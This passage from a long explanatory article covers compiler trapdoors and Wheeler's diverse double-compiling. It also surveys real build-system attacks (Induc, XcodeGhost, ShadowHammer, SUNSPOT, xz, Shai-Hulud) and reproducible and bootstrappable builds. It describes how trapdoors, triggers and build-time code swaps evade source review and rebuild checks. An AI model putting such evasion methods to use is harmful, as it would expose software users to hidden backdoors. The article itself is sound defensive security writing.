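Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to check the GCC executables that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. Jakub Jelinek of Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, tried to supply the missing build details, but Hatcher still could not recreate the executables. Fedora had not recorded everything that affected them, and some of the software they depended on was not in the distribution. Wheeler adds that distributions often update their compiler several times before a release without recompiling everything else, so a released executable may have been compiled by an intermediate version that was never released.

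Wheeler therefore built a new executable of GCC 3.0.4 on Fedora 9, starting from the GCC 4.3 that came with it. His trusted compiler was version 11.0 of Intel's C++ compiler, icc, which also compiles C. He thought icc was unlikely to share much code with GCC, because icc is proprietary and GCC's licence would not allow Intel to include GCC's code in it. He chose GCC 3.0.4 partly because icc gave error messages on GCC 3.4.4, 4.0.4 and 4.1.2, and Fedora's GCC could not compile GCC 3.1.1.

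Three obstacles remained:

- GCC stores the full path of its working directory in the executable, so both builds had to use `/home/dwheeler/thesis/work`.
- The build scripts used an old form of a standard command, `tail`, which Fedora's version no longer accepted. Wheeler had to switch on the older behaviour.
- GCC's documentation said that each stage of the build recompiled everything, but the scripts copied one library, libiberty, from the first stage into the second. The final executable therefore mixed code from two compilers, one of which was whichever compiler had started the build.

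The last problem took Wheeler a long time to find. He changed the scripts so that they recompiled the library, and all seven files that make up the compiler then matched bit for bit:

| File | Purpose | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| `cc1` | The C compiler itself | 6,247,750 |
| `cpp0` | Preprocessor | 357,174 |
| `collect2` | Prepares start-up routines for the linker | 322,865 |
| `cpp` | Starts the preprocessor | 262,885 |
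| `xgcc` | Starts the other programs in order | 260,862 |
| `tradcpp0` | Preprocessor for older C code | 207,220 |
| `libgcc_s.so` | Support library | 195,985 |

The test shows that DDC can handle a large industrial compiler. The test left out the assembler, the linker, the standard C library and the operating system. Wheeler thinks adding them would only take more work, but judging by the trouble one library caused, the extra work could be considerable.

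### Later uses

If two starting compilers lead to different results, the defender does not know which one caused the difference. Skrimstad (2018), in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, therefore used three. Skrimstad wrote a self-reproducing trapdoor for the Go compiler that made a "Hello, World!" program print "There is a trap door." instead, and planted it in Go 1.11beta1. Skrimstad then rebuilt that version from clean source, starting once each from the infected compiler, Go 1.10.3 and GCC 8.1.0, which includes a separate Go compiler.

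The builds had to run in the same directory, and Skrimstad excluded two folders of temporary files that changed with each build. All the other files matched between the builds that started from Go 1.10.3 and GCC, while the build from the infected compiler differed. Skrimstad points out that the two matching compilers could still share another trapdoor, and that two matching results give no more assurance than ordinary DDC. A vote among three compilers also identifies the wrong one if two of them contain the same trapdoor.

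The best-known use of diverse double-compiling outside a university involved GNU Mes, a small C compiler and Scheme interpreter used as a starting point for rebuilding other software. According to Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019), developers at a meeting in Marrakesh compiled Mes on three Linux distributions, GNU Guix, Nix and Debian, using a different major version of GCC on each. They then used each result to compile Mes again. The three final files were identical, and a later build starting from tcc produced the same file.

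Wheeler welcomed this as a real application of DDC but thought it added only limited confidence. Three of the builds relied on GCC, and the distributions also shared the Linux kernel and the same C library, though in different versions. The tcc build is better evidence because tcc has separate source code, but Wheeler found few details about that build, and GCC may well have compiled the copy of tcc it used. The developers hoped to add Clang and Microsoft's C compiler.

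Most of the other work comes from KTH, a university in Stockholm. Niklas Rosencrantz's master's thesis there (2023), which Wheeler lists as a follow-up to his own work, demonstrates a compiler trapdoor for a hypothetical bitcoin theft and uses DDC to defend against it. CHAINS, a KTH research project, automated DDC to publish checked releases of tcc. These releases seem to have attracted few users. Ecosyste.ms' *tcc-hardened* (2025), an entry in an index of open-source projects, shows one "star" from another programmer and no changes after June 2025.

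Another KTH project, Nyberg and Lundell's *DDC4j*, applies diverse double-compiling to Java. It illustrates the threat with an infected copy of javac, the standard Java compiler. The *ddc4j* entry in the Ecosyste.ms index lists the work as a bachelor's thesis.

### How diversity is gained and lost

A match is stronger evidence when the trusted compiler and the compiler under test have less in common. Separate source code helps, but it is not enough if one compiler was used to build the other. An infected cA that compiled the first version of cT years ago could have added a routine to cT that detects cA's source and reinserts the trapdoor. Wheeler suggests that the attacker might hide this code in the routines that read and write files. He considers the attack difficult because programmers often inspect the machine code of those routines to make them faster, and because the attacker would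 have had to know about cT when its development had barely begun.

GCC is probably the most likely common ancestor, since people have used it to build so many other compilers. It was involved on both sides of the tcc test and in at least three of the Mes builds. It may also be a common ancestor of two of Skrimstad's starting compilers, because Go 1.10.3 descends from a version written in C, which GCC could have compiled.

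The defender can confirm that an old compiler predates cA by using the original disks or comparing copies that different people have kept. A newer compiler gives less assurance, because an attacker could have given it triggers for compilers that already existed. An older version of cA is also a poor choice unless the compiler has changed almost completely since, because an attacker may have infected an ancestor of both versions.

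An emulator provides some of the benefit of a different processor and operating system at less cost. In either case, Wheeler recommends a machine that runs nothing else and has little or no network connection.

Finally, as Draper and McDermott proposed, the defender can disguise the source text by renaming variables, reordering statements or translating the program into another language. Hatcher noticed that such changes can also reveal hidden assumptions. If a compiler passes DDC but fails after a change that should make no difference, its source must depend on something the language does not guarantee.

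### An attacker who can reach the check

An attacker who controls the machine doing the check could replace stage2 with a copy of cA, so the files would match whatever cA contained.

A less obvious attack uses the system that cA normally runs on. Wheeler describes an operating system that provides a clean copy of the compiler when someone reads the file but runs a corrupted copy when someone compiles a program. DDC would then give a correct result for the clean copy, which is not the one that runs. The defender can avoid this by shutting the system down and reading its disk from another machine. But the operating system might store a clean file and alter it only while loading it. To rule this out, the defender has to treat the loader and the operating system as part of the compiler and check them too.

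Programs that process an executable after compilation also need checking. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates a self-reproducing trapdoor in `strip`, a tool that removes unneeded data from executables.

The attacker could also corrupt the trusted compiler in advance, but would usually have to guess which one the defender will choose. Suppose there are five suitable compilers, and the defender may use any of them to check any other. Each compiler would need one trigger for its own source, to keep its trapdoor, and one for each of the other four, to produce a false match. That makes 25 triggers, all of which must keep working as the compilers change.

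Even a genuine match applies only to the file that was tested. Another file with the same name and version number may still contain a trapdoor. Wheeler proposes that governments or other widely trusted organisations run DDC on important compilers and publish checksums of the source and the executable, so that users can compare their own copies. Anyone who distrusts those organisations could repeat the check if the source is available.

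### Malicious code that passes through the source

Wheeler calls it a "pop-up" attack when an attacker adds a trapdoor to one release's source and removes it from the next. He recommends running DDC on every release before anyone uses it as a compiler, or at least at unpredictable intervals. The infected release would still pass DDC because its executable matches its malicious source, so reviewers also need to read every change to the source.

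Reviewers may also mistake malicious code for harmless code. Programmers have held contests for writing such code, and in 2003 somebody tried to insert some into the Linux kernel. Some tricks depend on layout, such as text that looks like a comment but is not, and automatically reformatting the source will expose them. Others imitate common mistakes, such as typing `=` instead of `==` in C, which tools can flag. Wheeler expects a self-reproducing trapdoor to be harder to disguise as a mistake, because nobody writes one by accident.

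A more worrying method uses bugs already in a compiler. Wheeler cites a 2015 demonstration by Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr, who used a compiler bug to put a backdoor into `sudo`, a program that gives users administrator rights. The source looked harmless, but the compiler mistranslated it in a way that helped the attacker. In principle, someone could do the same to a compiler. If the bug comes from a mistake in sP, then both cP and stage1 will mistranslate the attacker's line in sA, and stage2 will match cA. Theorem 1 excludes this case by assumption, but the defender cannot easily confirm that assumption. The attack stops working when someone fixes the bug in the parent's source.

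### False alarms and missing compilers

For honest developers, the most common problem is probably a mismatch with an innocent cause. Some file formats include the time of compilation, so two builds differ even if everything else is the same. The archive that held tcc's support library had such a format, so Wheeler compared the file that went into the archive instead. Another solution is to have the system give both builds the same time.

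The date an operating system stores with a file is less of a problem. A corrupted compiler could read that date and change its behaviour accordingly, but the instructions for doing so would have to be in the file itself. If the file matches stage2, those instructions are also in the source, where a reviewer can find them.

Small differences between the files can hide an attack, so a defender who ignores them would have to show that each one is harmless even if an adversary chose it. Wheeler prefers to make the files identical first and then examine any later steps separately. Programs that save old compilation results can also spoil the check, because they may return a result from the wrong compiler. Wheeler removed one, `ccache`, before testing GCC.

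Some languages have only one compiler, and some compilers use features that no other compiler supports. The defender can then extend an existing compiler, rewrite the difficult parts of the source or write a new compiler that handles only this one program. Developers could make the task easier by writing their compilers in a small, standard part of the language. GCC moved away from this in 2010, when its steering committee allowed C++ in its source, so, as Wheeler notes, checking GCC now takes a C++ compiler. He also worries that patents, or copyright in programming interfaces, could make it illegal to write a second compiler for some languages.

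### Hardware

Microcode and the program that starts a computer are software, so DDC can cover them in the usual way. Chips are harder to cover, and the corresponding threat would be a machine that secretly alters the chips it helps to make so that they alter later chips. Wheeler considers this much less likely than a compiler trapdoor. Equipment for making hardware usually works at a much lower level than the design, so it would have trouble identifying what it was making, and attackers have simpler ways to tamper with a chip.

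The main technical problem in applying DDC to chips would be the final comparison. No simple test can tell whether two chips are identical, as a simple program can for two files. Wheeler suggests electron microscopes, perhaps together with electrical tests. But real chips have small manufacturing defects, so a sensitive test would find differences between unaltered chips, while a less sensitive one might miss an attack. The alteration can be tiny. In 2016, University of Michigan researchers demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2, whose backdoor needs as little as one extra gate (a basic switching element) and responds only to an unlikely sequence of events. Wheeler sees some hope in an X-ray method, reported in 2019, that may be able to map a whole chip without damaging it.

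The defender would also need to know what the chip should look like, which even its designers often do not know. They buy parts of the design from other companies under contracts that forbid them to see the details, and manufacturers adjust the layout without telling them. Even if the defender solved these problems, the result would apply only to the chip under the microscope, and another chip from the same batch could differ.

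## Attacks on compilers and build systems found in use, 2009–2026

Attackers have tampered with widely used development tools several times since 2009. Some attacks planted hidden code in every program a tool built, and some also spread from one developer's computer to another. But no public report describes an attacker using the full self-reproducing compiler trapdoor. The compiler that PWB copied from Thompson in 1975 is still the only well-documented case of a compiler with this trapdoor reaching people who did not know about it.

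### Induc, a virus in Delphi's library

The Induc virus of 2009 came closest to a self-reproducing compiler trapdoor. It infected Delphi, a language and set of tools for writing Windows programs. According to Kaspersky's *A short history of Induc*, an infected program searched the computer for a copy of Delphi. If it found one, it added its own code to a copy of a standard library file's source, compiled the result with Delphi and deleted the altered source. Delphi includes this library in the programs it builds, so every program then compiled on that computer contained the virus, even if its own source was clean. When another developer ran one of these programs, the virus infected that developer's copy of Delphi too.

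The first version also had to solve the quine problem. *Win32/Induc.C* (Lipovský, 2011), an analysis by a researcher at the antivirus company ESET, reports that the virus wrote all of its code into the library's source as ordinary Delphi text. An infected executable therefore had to write out its own source, as Thompson's `repronih` does. Lipovský thinks that Thompson's lecture influenced the virus.

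Induc infected a library and left the compiler unchanged, so the compiler accurately translated the infected code. Recompiling the library from its original source should have produced a clean copy, at least until an infected program ran on that computer again. Thompson's trapdoor survived such a rebuild. Induc also had no trigger for recognising a compiler, so a compiler written in Delphi could have carried the virus only as any other Delphi program would.

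A Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified Induc on 12 August 2009 and sent samples to antivirus companies. It had already spread widely. Cluley, in *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses*, reported that the security company Sophos received more than 3,000 different infected programs in about a day, and ESET counted over 30,000 in its first 24 hours. These are counts of files, so they do not show how many computers had the virus. Infected programs included a popular media player, a messaging program and some Brazilian software for stealing bank details, whose developers had evidently caught the virus themselves.

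Induc seems to have gone undetected for about seven to nine months. Kaspersky wrote that it had been more than a year, but the earliest infected files Kaspersky found were from November or December 2008, and Alekseev dated the first ones to January 2009. Induc stayed hidden because it did nothing except spread. It stole no data and made no network connections, so antivirus programs had no suspicious behaviour to detect. Some companies had even put infected programs on their lists of safe software.

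Induc.C, a harmful version of the virus, appeared in August 2011. It infected a different Delphi library file, spread to ordinary programs on USB sticks and downloaded other malware, including a password stealer. Kaspersky had doubted in 2009 that criminals would adopt Induc's method, because they had plenty of simpler ones. A criminal had now used it, although Lipovský's analysis suggests that this was the virus's original author.

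### Altered copies of Xcode and a Microsoft linker

XcodeGhost also left the compiler unchanged and added a file for it to use. Xcode is Apple's set of tools for writing iPhone and Mac programs. The installer was nearly 3 GB and downloaded slowly in China, so some developers got it from other sources. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that somebody posted links on Chinese developers' forums to copies on a file-sharing service. All the copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 contained extra files.

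One of these had the same name as a standard Apple component and sat in a folder Xcode searches by default. The linker, which joins compiled code and library code into a finished executable, therefore added it to every iPhone app the developer built. The code sent information about the phone and the app to the attackers. Apple's reviewers let infected apps into the App Store, probably because this behaviour was fairly mild.

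Chinese developers disclosed XcodeGhost in September 2015, and researchers at Alibaba published the first analysis. The security company FireEye estimated that it had infected over 4,000 apps. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* quotes emails, made public in a 2021 court case, in which Apple employees counted 128 million customers who had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps. Apple said it had no information suggesting that anyone had used the malware to do harm.

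In ShadowHammer, a campaign disclosed in 2019, the attackers altered a build tool. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* describes a copy of Microsoft's linker that loaded a malicious module. When the linker tried to open a common library, the module substituted a malicious one, but only if the name of the program being built matched a name stored in the module. This condition is a trigger in Wheeler's sense, and it limited the attack to the intended program.

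The targets were Asian game companies. ESET (2019) found backdoors in two games and a gaming platform, and according to Tripwire, Kaspersky recorded 92,000 computers running the infected games. Kaspersky found the linker because somebody had uploaded it, with some of the infected games, to a public malware-scanning service in late 2018. Kaspersky could not tell how the linker had got onto the developers' computers.

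ShadowHammer is better known for an attack on the computer maker ASUS, which reached over 57,000 users of Kaspersky's software. That figure does not include victims of the linker attack. In the ASUS attack, the intruders patched a 2015 executable, much as Karger and Schell had patched a finished Multics routine, and signed it with ASUS's own certificates.

### Build scripts and source files

Other attackers changed a program's build instructions or source code. Octopus Scanner, which GitHub investigated in 2020, infected projects made with NetBeans, a set of tools for writing Java programs. GitHub's *The Octopus Scanner Malware* explains that the malware added a file to each project it found and changed the build script so that the file ran during every build. The finished program then contained code that infected any computer it ran on. In some cases this code was Octopus Scanner itself,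 which could then infect that computer's NetBeans projects.

GitHub first planned to delete the added file and repair the build scripts, but this would not have been enough because the malware had also infected ready-made libraries that the projects needed. GitHub found 26 infected projects, whose owners apparently did not know they were publishing malware. CNCF's *The Octopus Scanner Malware* notes that nobody knows how many developers copied and built these projects. The investigation began in March 2020 with a tip from a security researcher known as JJ, but somebody had uploaded a related sample to a scanning service in May 2018.

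SUNSPOT, the program that put a backdoor into SolarWinds' Orion software in 2020, made its change only while a build was running. SolarWinds sold Orion to companies and government agencies for managing their networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the steps:

1. SUNSPOT checked every second whether Microsoft's build program was running on SolarWinds' build server.
2. If it was, SUNSPOT read the program's memory to find out whether it was building Orion.
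3. It then replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, after checking that both files were the ones it expected. A mismatch could have made the build fail and led the developers to investigate.
4. When the build ended, SUNSPOT put the original file back.

The attackers also turned off compiler warnings around their code so that none would appear in the build logs. Developers who read the source before or after the build would have found nothing wrong, just as with Thompson's compiler. But the compiler itself was not compromised, so building the same source on a clean computer would have produced a copy of Orion without the backdoor.

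SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received an infected update, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The attackers then broke into far fewer of them: nine federal agencies and 100 companies, according to the Washington Times (2021). The security company FireEye uncovered the attack after detecting an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020.

Someone using the name Jia Tan planted the 2024 backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools that is part of most Linux systems, after helping to maintain the project for about two years. The archives released for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 included a build script that was not in the project's public repository. During a build, the script took hidden code from files that looked like test data and added it to the xz library. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so the hidden code gave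 the attacker a way in. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. He announced the discovery on 29 March 2024, before the infected versions had spread much beyond test releases of Linux.

More recent attacks have spread through the places where developers get code. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found an npm key, it used the key to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. The worm copied itself very effectively this way, but anyone could read the malicious code in the published packages.

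Some attackers have targeted people who build programs from source. Sophos examined the published source code of Sakura RAT, a program for secretly controlling other people's computers. The program would not have worked if built, but its project file contained a long, suspicious command set to run before the build. Sophos found many other repositories with backdoors, and their hosts removed most of them. Anyone who compiled such a project, perhaps to avoid a ready-made executable, would have run the attacker's command.

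### How close the cases come

In the table, "clean rebuild" means building a program again from clean source with the same tools on the same computer.

| Case | Was the compiler altered? | Would a clean rebuild stay infected? | Did it copy itself onward? | Known scale | How it was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induc, 2009 | No, a library was | Yes | Yes, when infected programs ran | Over 30,000 infected files in a day | A programmer noticed it |
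| XcodeGhost, 2015 | No, a file was added | Yes | No | 128 million customers, over 2,500 apps | App developers disclosed it |
| ShadowHammer (games), 2019 | No, but the linker was | Yes, for the targeted program | Not reported | 92,000 computers | Upload to a malware scanner |
| Octopus Scanner, 2020 | No, build scripts and libraries were | Yes, while the malware was active | Yes, through projects and programs | 26 projects, unknown number of users | Researcher's tip |
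| SUNSPOT, 2020 | No | Yes, while SUNSPOT was running | No | Nearly 18,000 customers received it | A victim investigated its own intrusion |
| xz, 2024 | No | No, the released source was infected | No | Mostly test releases of Linux | Slow logins |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | No | No, the packages were infected | Yes, with stolen keys | Hundreds of packages | Developers noticed malicious releases |

None of the seven attacks meets the full definition, but Induc and the altered ShadowHammer linker each had part of Thompson's design. Induc could reproduce its own source and survive the recompilation of other programs, but it had no trigger for when a compiler was being compiled. The ShadowHammer linker recognised its target and changed it during the build, but Kaspersky did not report that it could infect a new linker.

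Mike Stute's account, if true, describes a self-reproducing compiler trapdoor found in use. Wheeler came across it after finishing his dissertation, in Stute's online answer to the question "What is a coder's worst nightmare?" Stute recalled spending 15 days trying to change a program that kept displaying hidden messages, until he realised that the compiler was adding them. Recompiling the compiler from source did not help, because a former graduate student had altered it to infect itself. Stute and his colleagues then found that it also added a secret password to the login program.

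This would be a complete self-reproducing trapdoor. But Wheeler's page gives only Stute's account, with no second witness or surviving code, and the login password closely matches the example in Thompson's lecture. The story is plausible because Thompson's version was so short, but it remains unconfirmed.

The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried. Induc went unnoticed for months because it had no payload, and a trapdoor that rarely acted could also stay hidden. However, several of the attacks in the table were discovered because somebody noticed odd behaviour.

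### Whether anyone needs the full attack

Cox offers a simpler explanation for the missing cases: "No one needs Ken's backdoor". Most people run executables without having the source. Even when the source is public, hardly anyone checks that the executable matches it, and programmers routinely download and run code by strangers. A recent example is DAEMON Tools, a Windows program for opening disk images. NewMaxx (2026) reported in *DAEMON Tools Supply-Chain Compromise* that the official website had been distributing infected installers, signed with the vendor's own certificate, since 8 April. Users download the program ready-made, so the attackers did not have to hide anything from people who compile it themselves.

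Wheeler answers, as he answered Thompson, that defenders already know how to detect the easier attacks. They can read the source, or recompile it and compare the result with the executable they received.

The incidents support Wheeler on what defenders could have done. Checking Apple's signature on Xcode would have revealed the extra files. A reproducible build of Orion on a clean computer would have differed from the version SolarWinds shipped, and comparing the xz archive with the public repository would have exposed the added script. But no such check stopped any of these attacks before infected software reached users. A known means of detection deters attackers only if people use it, so Cox is probably right about why they have not bothered with anything more elaborate.

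Reading the executables helped too, although mostly after somebody was already suspicious. Palo Alto Networks found XcodeGhost's code inside a music app from the App Store by turning the executable back into readable code. Kaspersky noticed that the malicious code in the infected games came before the game's own code, which suggested the attackers had added it during the build. So a skilled analyst who knows which file to examine can check an executable, contrary to the old premise that nobody can.

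Automatic scanning did much worse. GitHub looked up six files related to Octopus Scanner on VirusTotal, which runs about 60 antivirus engines on each file. Between 1 and 16 engines flagged each one. These were ordinary malicious files that had been in circulation for months or years, and a few extra instructions inside a large compiler would presumably be harder to spot.

Another reason attackers may not have needed self-reproduction is that Delphi, Xcode and Microsoft's linker all reach developers as finished executables. The game companies were never going to rebuild Microsoft's linker from source, so an altered copy would last until somebody replaced it, and the attackers would have gained nothing from being able to infect a new linker. Self-reproduction is useful mainly against people who build their own compilers, such as compiler developers and the makers of Linux distributions. If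 more of them start comparing executables with rebuilt copies, the easier attacks will become riskier and a compiler trapdoor will look more attractive.

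## Rebuilding toolchains from source and proving compilers correct, 2011–2026

Since 2011, programmers have put a lot of work into comparing executables with rebuilt copies. Bitcoin Core's developers started that year, so that users could check that nobody had altered the program to steal their wallets. The Tor Browser's developers followed two years later because they feared targeted attacks on their users. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) also mentions a group that had made GCC and other GNU tools reproducible much earlier but did not tell the public until 25 years later.

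Others have tried to reduce the number of executables that need checking, or to prove that a compiler is correct. People sometimes confuse the three aims:

- A reproducible build shows that an executable came from a particular source and particular tools.
- A bootstrappable build starts from a small binary seed, meaning the executables that people must accept without building them from source.
- A verified compiler comes with a computer-checked proof that it translates programs correctly.

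A reproducible build does not stop a self-reproducing trapdoor by itself. A bootstrappable build can, because it never runs the suspect compiler, but only if people can check the seed and the underlying machine is sound. A proof of the compiler's correctness can also stop the trapdoor if it covers the executable as well as the source.

### What makes two builds differ

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files bit for bit. Levsen (2026), a developer who has worked on reproducible builds since 2014, says in the talk *reproduce.debian.net* that timestamps are by far the most common reason builds fail this test, followed by file paths.

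Both are inputs that nobody meant to include. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, describes how Go's developers found and removed many of them:

- **Time.** Archive formats such as zip store the time when each file last changed. Go's packaging program now copies a fixed time from a file in the source code. Many other projects take the time from a setting called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`.
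- **Paths.** Compilers record where the source files were so that crash reports can name them. For its releases, Go replaces the folder's name with one that is the same on every machine.
- **Order.** An operating system may list the files in a folder in a different order on another machine, and tasks that run at the same time may finish in a different order. Programmers can sort the list before using it.

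Sorting can also cause a difference, because a new version of the sorting routine may put equal items in a different order than the old one did. Go's developers therefore make the old compiler use the new version's sorting routine when it builds the new compiler.

Some differences are unavoidable. Apple's computers require a signature made with a secret key that Google cannot give to outsiders, so Go's checking program removes the signatures before comparing the files.

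### Debian and other distributions in 2026

Debian has two testing services. The older one deliberately varies the build conditions to find out what causes differences. The newer one, reproduce.debian.net, repeats Debian's own build as closely as it can and compares the result with the package that users download. Levsen gave these results in May 2026 for trixie, the current release, and forky, the next one:

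| Release and type of package | Identical | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| forky, for any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| forky, for 64-bit PCs | 97.2% | 512 |
| forky, for RISC-V processors | 91.6% | 338 |
| forky, for POWER processors | 91.1% | 531 |
| trixie, for any processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| trixie, for 64-bit PCs | 95.6% | 803 |

The low percentages for RISC-V and POWER probably reflect unfinished tests more than bad packages, since the number of failures is about the same as for PCs or lower.

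Debian has also started to enforce reproducibility. Since 2017 its policy had been that packages "should" build reproducibly. By May 2026 the release team was blocking new packages that do not build reproducibly, and existing ones that no longer do, from "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. Other unreproducible packages can stay for now. Maintainers who cannot fix a problem can ask for an exception, according to a mailing-list message from Debian (2026). Levsen considers reaching 100% reproducibility a political rather than a technical decision.

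In June, Reproducible Builds (2026) reported on a demonstration of repro-threshold, which can make a Debian system install only reproducible packages. This would help against attacks like the one on SolarWinds, where the official executable did not match the official source. The protection depends on who rebuilds the packages. Levsen counts only five or six rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, and asks users whether they want to put all their trust in him.

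### The same compiler on both sides

Matching builds do not rule out a compiler trapdoor, and neither would Spencer's comparison of checksums from several sites, for the same reason. An independent rebuilder looks up which tools Debian used and installs the same compiler. If that compiler is altered, both files contain the backdoor and still match. The process then "just reproducibly builds a malicious binary", as *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) puts it.

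*Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) points out that people usually reproduce a package in an identical environment supplied by the provider they are trying to check. Rebuilding this way would still catch a careless trapdoor, such as Thompson's first version, which grew each time PWB recompiled it.

*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, by Malka and colleagues, measured how far such a trapdoor could spread. The researchers altered only the `strip` tool, one of about twenty programs in the binary seed of the Linux distribution NixOS, and then built a complete graphical installer from unmodified source. Of the 3,791 programs they could test from the command line, 3,790 contained the alteration, and none of the distribution's functional tests failed.

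Anyone who repeated the build from the same seed would get the same corrupted files. Diverse double-compiling would not help if the defender changed only the compiler, because the altered `strip` would process the files on both sides of the comparison. The defender would have to replace the whole seed, or use one small enough to check.

### Go's chain of versions

Since version 1.21, the Go compiler's executables have depended only on Go's source code. A programmer can build them with any suitable Go compiler, on any operating system that Go supports, and should get the same files.

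Like DDC, this works because the build recompiles the source with the tools that the starting compiler produced. Cox notes that only programs that build themselves can achieve this, since the result of any other build also depends on the compiler used.

Programmers can follow the chain back to C without compiling every release. According to Go's installation guide, Go 1.4, the last version with a compiler written in C, can build any version up to 1.19. The shortest route to a recent version is therefore:

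C compiler → Go 1.4 → Go 1.17 → Go 1.20 → Go 1.22 → Go 1.24 → Go 1.26

Google builds each Go release on a Linux machine and a Windows machine and does not publish it unless the results match. Anyone can check the current versions with gorebuild, which rebuilds them and compares the results with the official downloads. Go's website runs it daily. The run that Go (2026) published on 19 January took just over two hours, and all the files for a test release of Go 1.26 passed.

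The daily run could miss a trapdoor that had already spread through the official Go executables. The source code of gorebuild, published by Go (2023), shows that by default it downloads an executable of an earlier Go version and starts from that. The published command for the daily run doesn't change this setting. In full mode, gorebuild builds each earlier version from source, back to Go 1.4. Such a trapdoor would then cause a mismatch, unless the C compiler used at the start contained a matching one.

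Cox also reproduced the Go executables in an Ubuntu package bit for bit, using a Mac and no Ubuntu software. If an attacker had altered Ubuntu's packaging tools, the rebuild on the Mac would have exposed the alteration, whereas a rebuild with those tools would have copied it.

People outside Google also check the downloads. *verifying go reproducible builds* describes Source Spotter, a service that does this. Its developer reused Google's code for removing Apple's signatures and at first could not tell whether that code might also remove a backdoor, but was satisfied that it would not after learning more about the file format.

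### From 357 bytes to GCC

The Go chain, like those of many other languages, begins with a C compiler. The developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, wanted to build the C compiler from source as well. Guix originally started from about 250 MiB of executables, and its developers announced that they had first removed about half of that. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, they explain how they reduced the root of the chain to one 357-byte program in 2023.

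The program is called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring comments. One line of its own source looks like this:

```
58 # POP_EAX
```

The `58` becomes a single byte, which a PC's processor executes as an instruction to fetch a value from memory. The rest of the line is a comment explaining the instruction. The translation doesn't rearrange or optimise anything, so a patient person could translate all 357 bytes by hand and compare them with the file. Guix's manual therefore treats the executable itself as source code.

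A program as small as the hex0 seed has little room for a trapdoor. Thompson's alteration added 2,194 bytes to the Unix C compiler, about six times the length of the whole seed. The comparison is rough, because he was writing for a different machine and did not need to save space. But a reader can account for every byte of hex0, which nobody could do for a modern compiler.

Each program in the chain builds the next from source:

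| Program | Source language | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal digits | Turns digits into bytes |
| hex1 | hex0 | Short labels for places in the code |
| hex2 | hex1 | Longer labels and absolute addresses |
| M0 | hex2 | A simple assembler, with names for instructions |
| cc_x86 | Assembly language | A first, very limited C compiler |
| M2-Planet | Simple C | A more capable C compiler |
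| Mes | Simple C | A Scheme interpreter, which runs a fuller C compiler |
| Tiny C Compiler | C | Enough of C to compile GCC |
| GCC 2.95.3, then 4.9.4 | C | A full industrial compiler |

The early programs only have to be able to build their successors. M0, for example, spares developers from writing a full assembler in hex2, according to the notes to *stage0 posix*, the project behind the early stages. The interpreter in Mes, which developers in Marrakesh checked with DDC in 2019, is about 5,000 lines of simple C. Guix builds more than 22,000 packages on this foundation.

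The chain goes through very old versions of GCC because newer ones need more software to build. GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8 in 2013, and the GNU C library has required Python since 2018. But GCC 2.95.3 cannot produce code for RISC-V processors, and the first version that can needs a C++ compiler. Ekaitz Zarraga therefore added RISC-V support to GCC 4.6.5, which predates the C++ requirement.

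Other languages need similar work. *Debootstrapping without Archeology*, by Courant, Lepiller and Scherer, describes how they built the OCaml compiler without an existing executable of it. They then used DDC to check the official compiler and found no self-reproducing trapdoor.

### Starting from a shell script

The 357-byte program works on only one type of processor, so each new type needs its own seed. Laurent Huberdeau, a master's student at the Université de Montréal, proposed starting from a POSIX shell instead in *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, completed in early 2026. A shell is the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems, and POSIX is the standard that defines its language. Nearly every Unix-like computer already has a POSIX shell.

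Huberdeau's compiler, pnut, translates C into shell scripts that people can read. Since pnut can compile itself, it also exists as a shell script, which serves as the seed. udem-dlteam's *Pnut*, the project's guide, describes the steps that follow:

1. The script compiles a second compiler, pnut-exe, into another shell script.
2. That script compiles pnut-exe again, this time into an executable, which is much faster.
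3. The executable compiles a few basic tools for handling files.
4. It then compiles the Tiny C Compiler, which recompiles itself a few times and can go on to build GCC.

In a February message to a mailing list, Huberdeau (2026) confirmed that pnut can build the Tiny C Compiler for 32-bit Linux.

The seed, a script of 6,226 lines in version 1.0, is much longer than hex0 but easier to read. udem-dlteam's *pnut-1.1*, a page of release notes, reports that comparing every line with the original C code took about ten hours. At that pace, roughly ten lines a minute, a reader could confirm that the two texts agree but would probably miss a subtle fault present in both.

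The shell is also a large compiled executable. *Pnut*, a page by NLnet, a foundation that funds the project, says pnut relies on DDC to guard against a compromised shell. The defender runs the same script in several shells, such as bash, dash and zsh, and checks that the results are identical. But the shells on a typical Linux system may all have been compiled with the same copy of GCC and share a C library, so shells from an unrelated operating system would be a better test.

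### What people still have to trust

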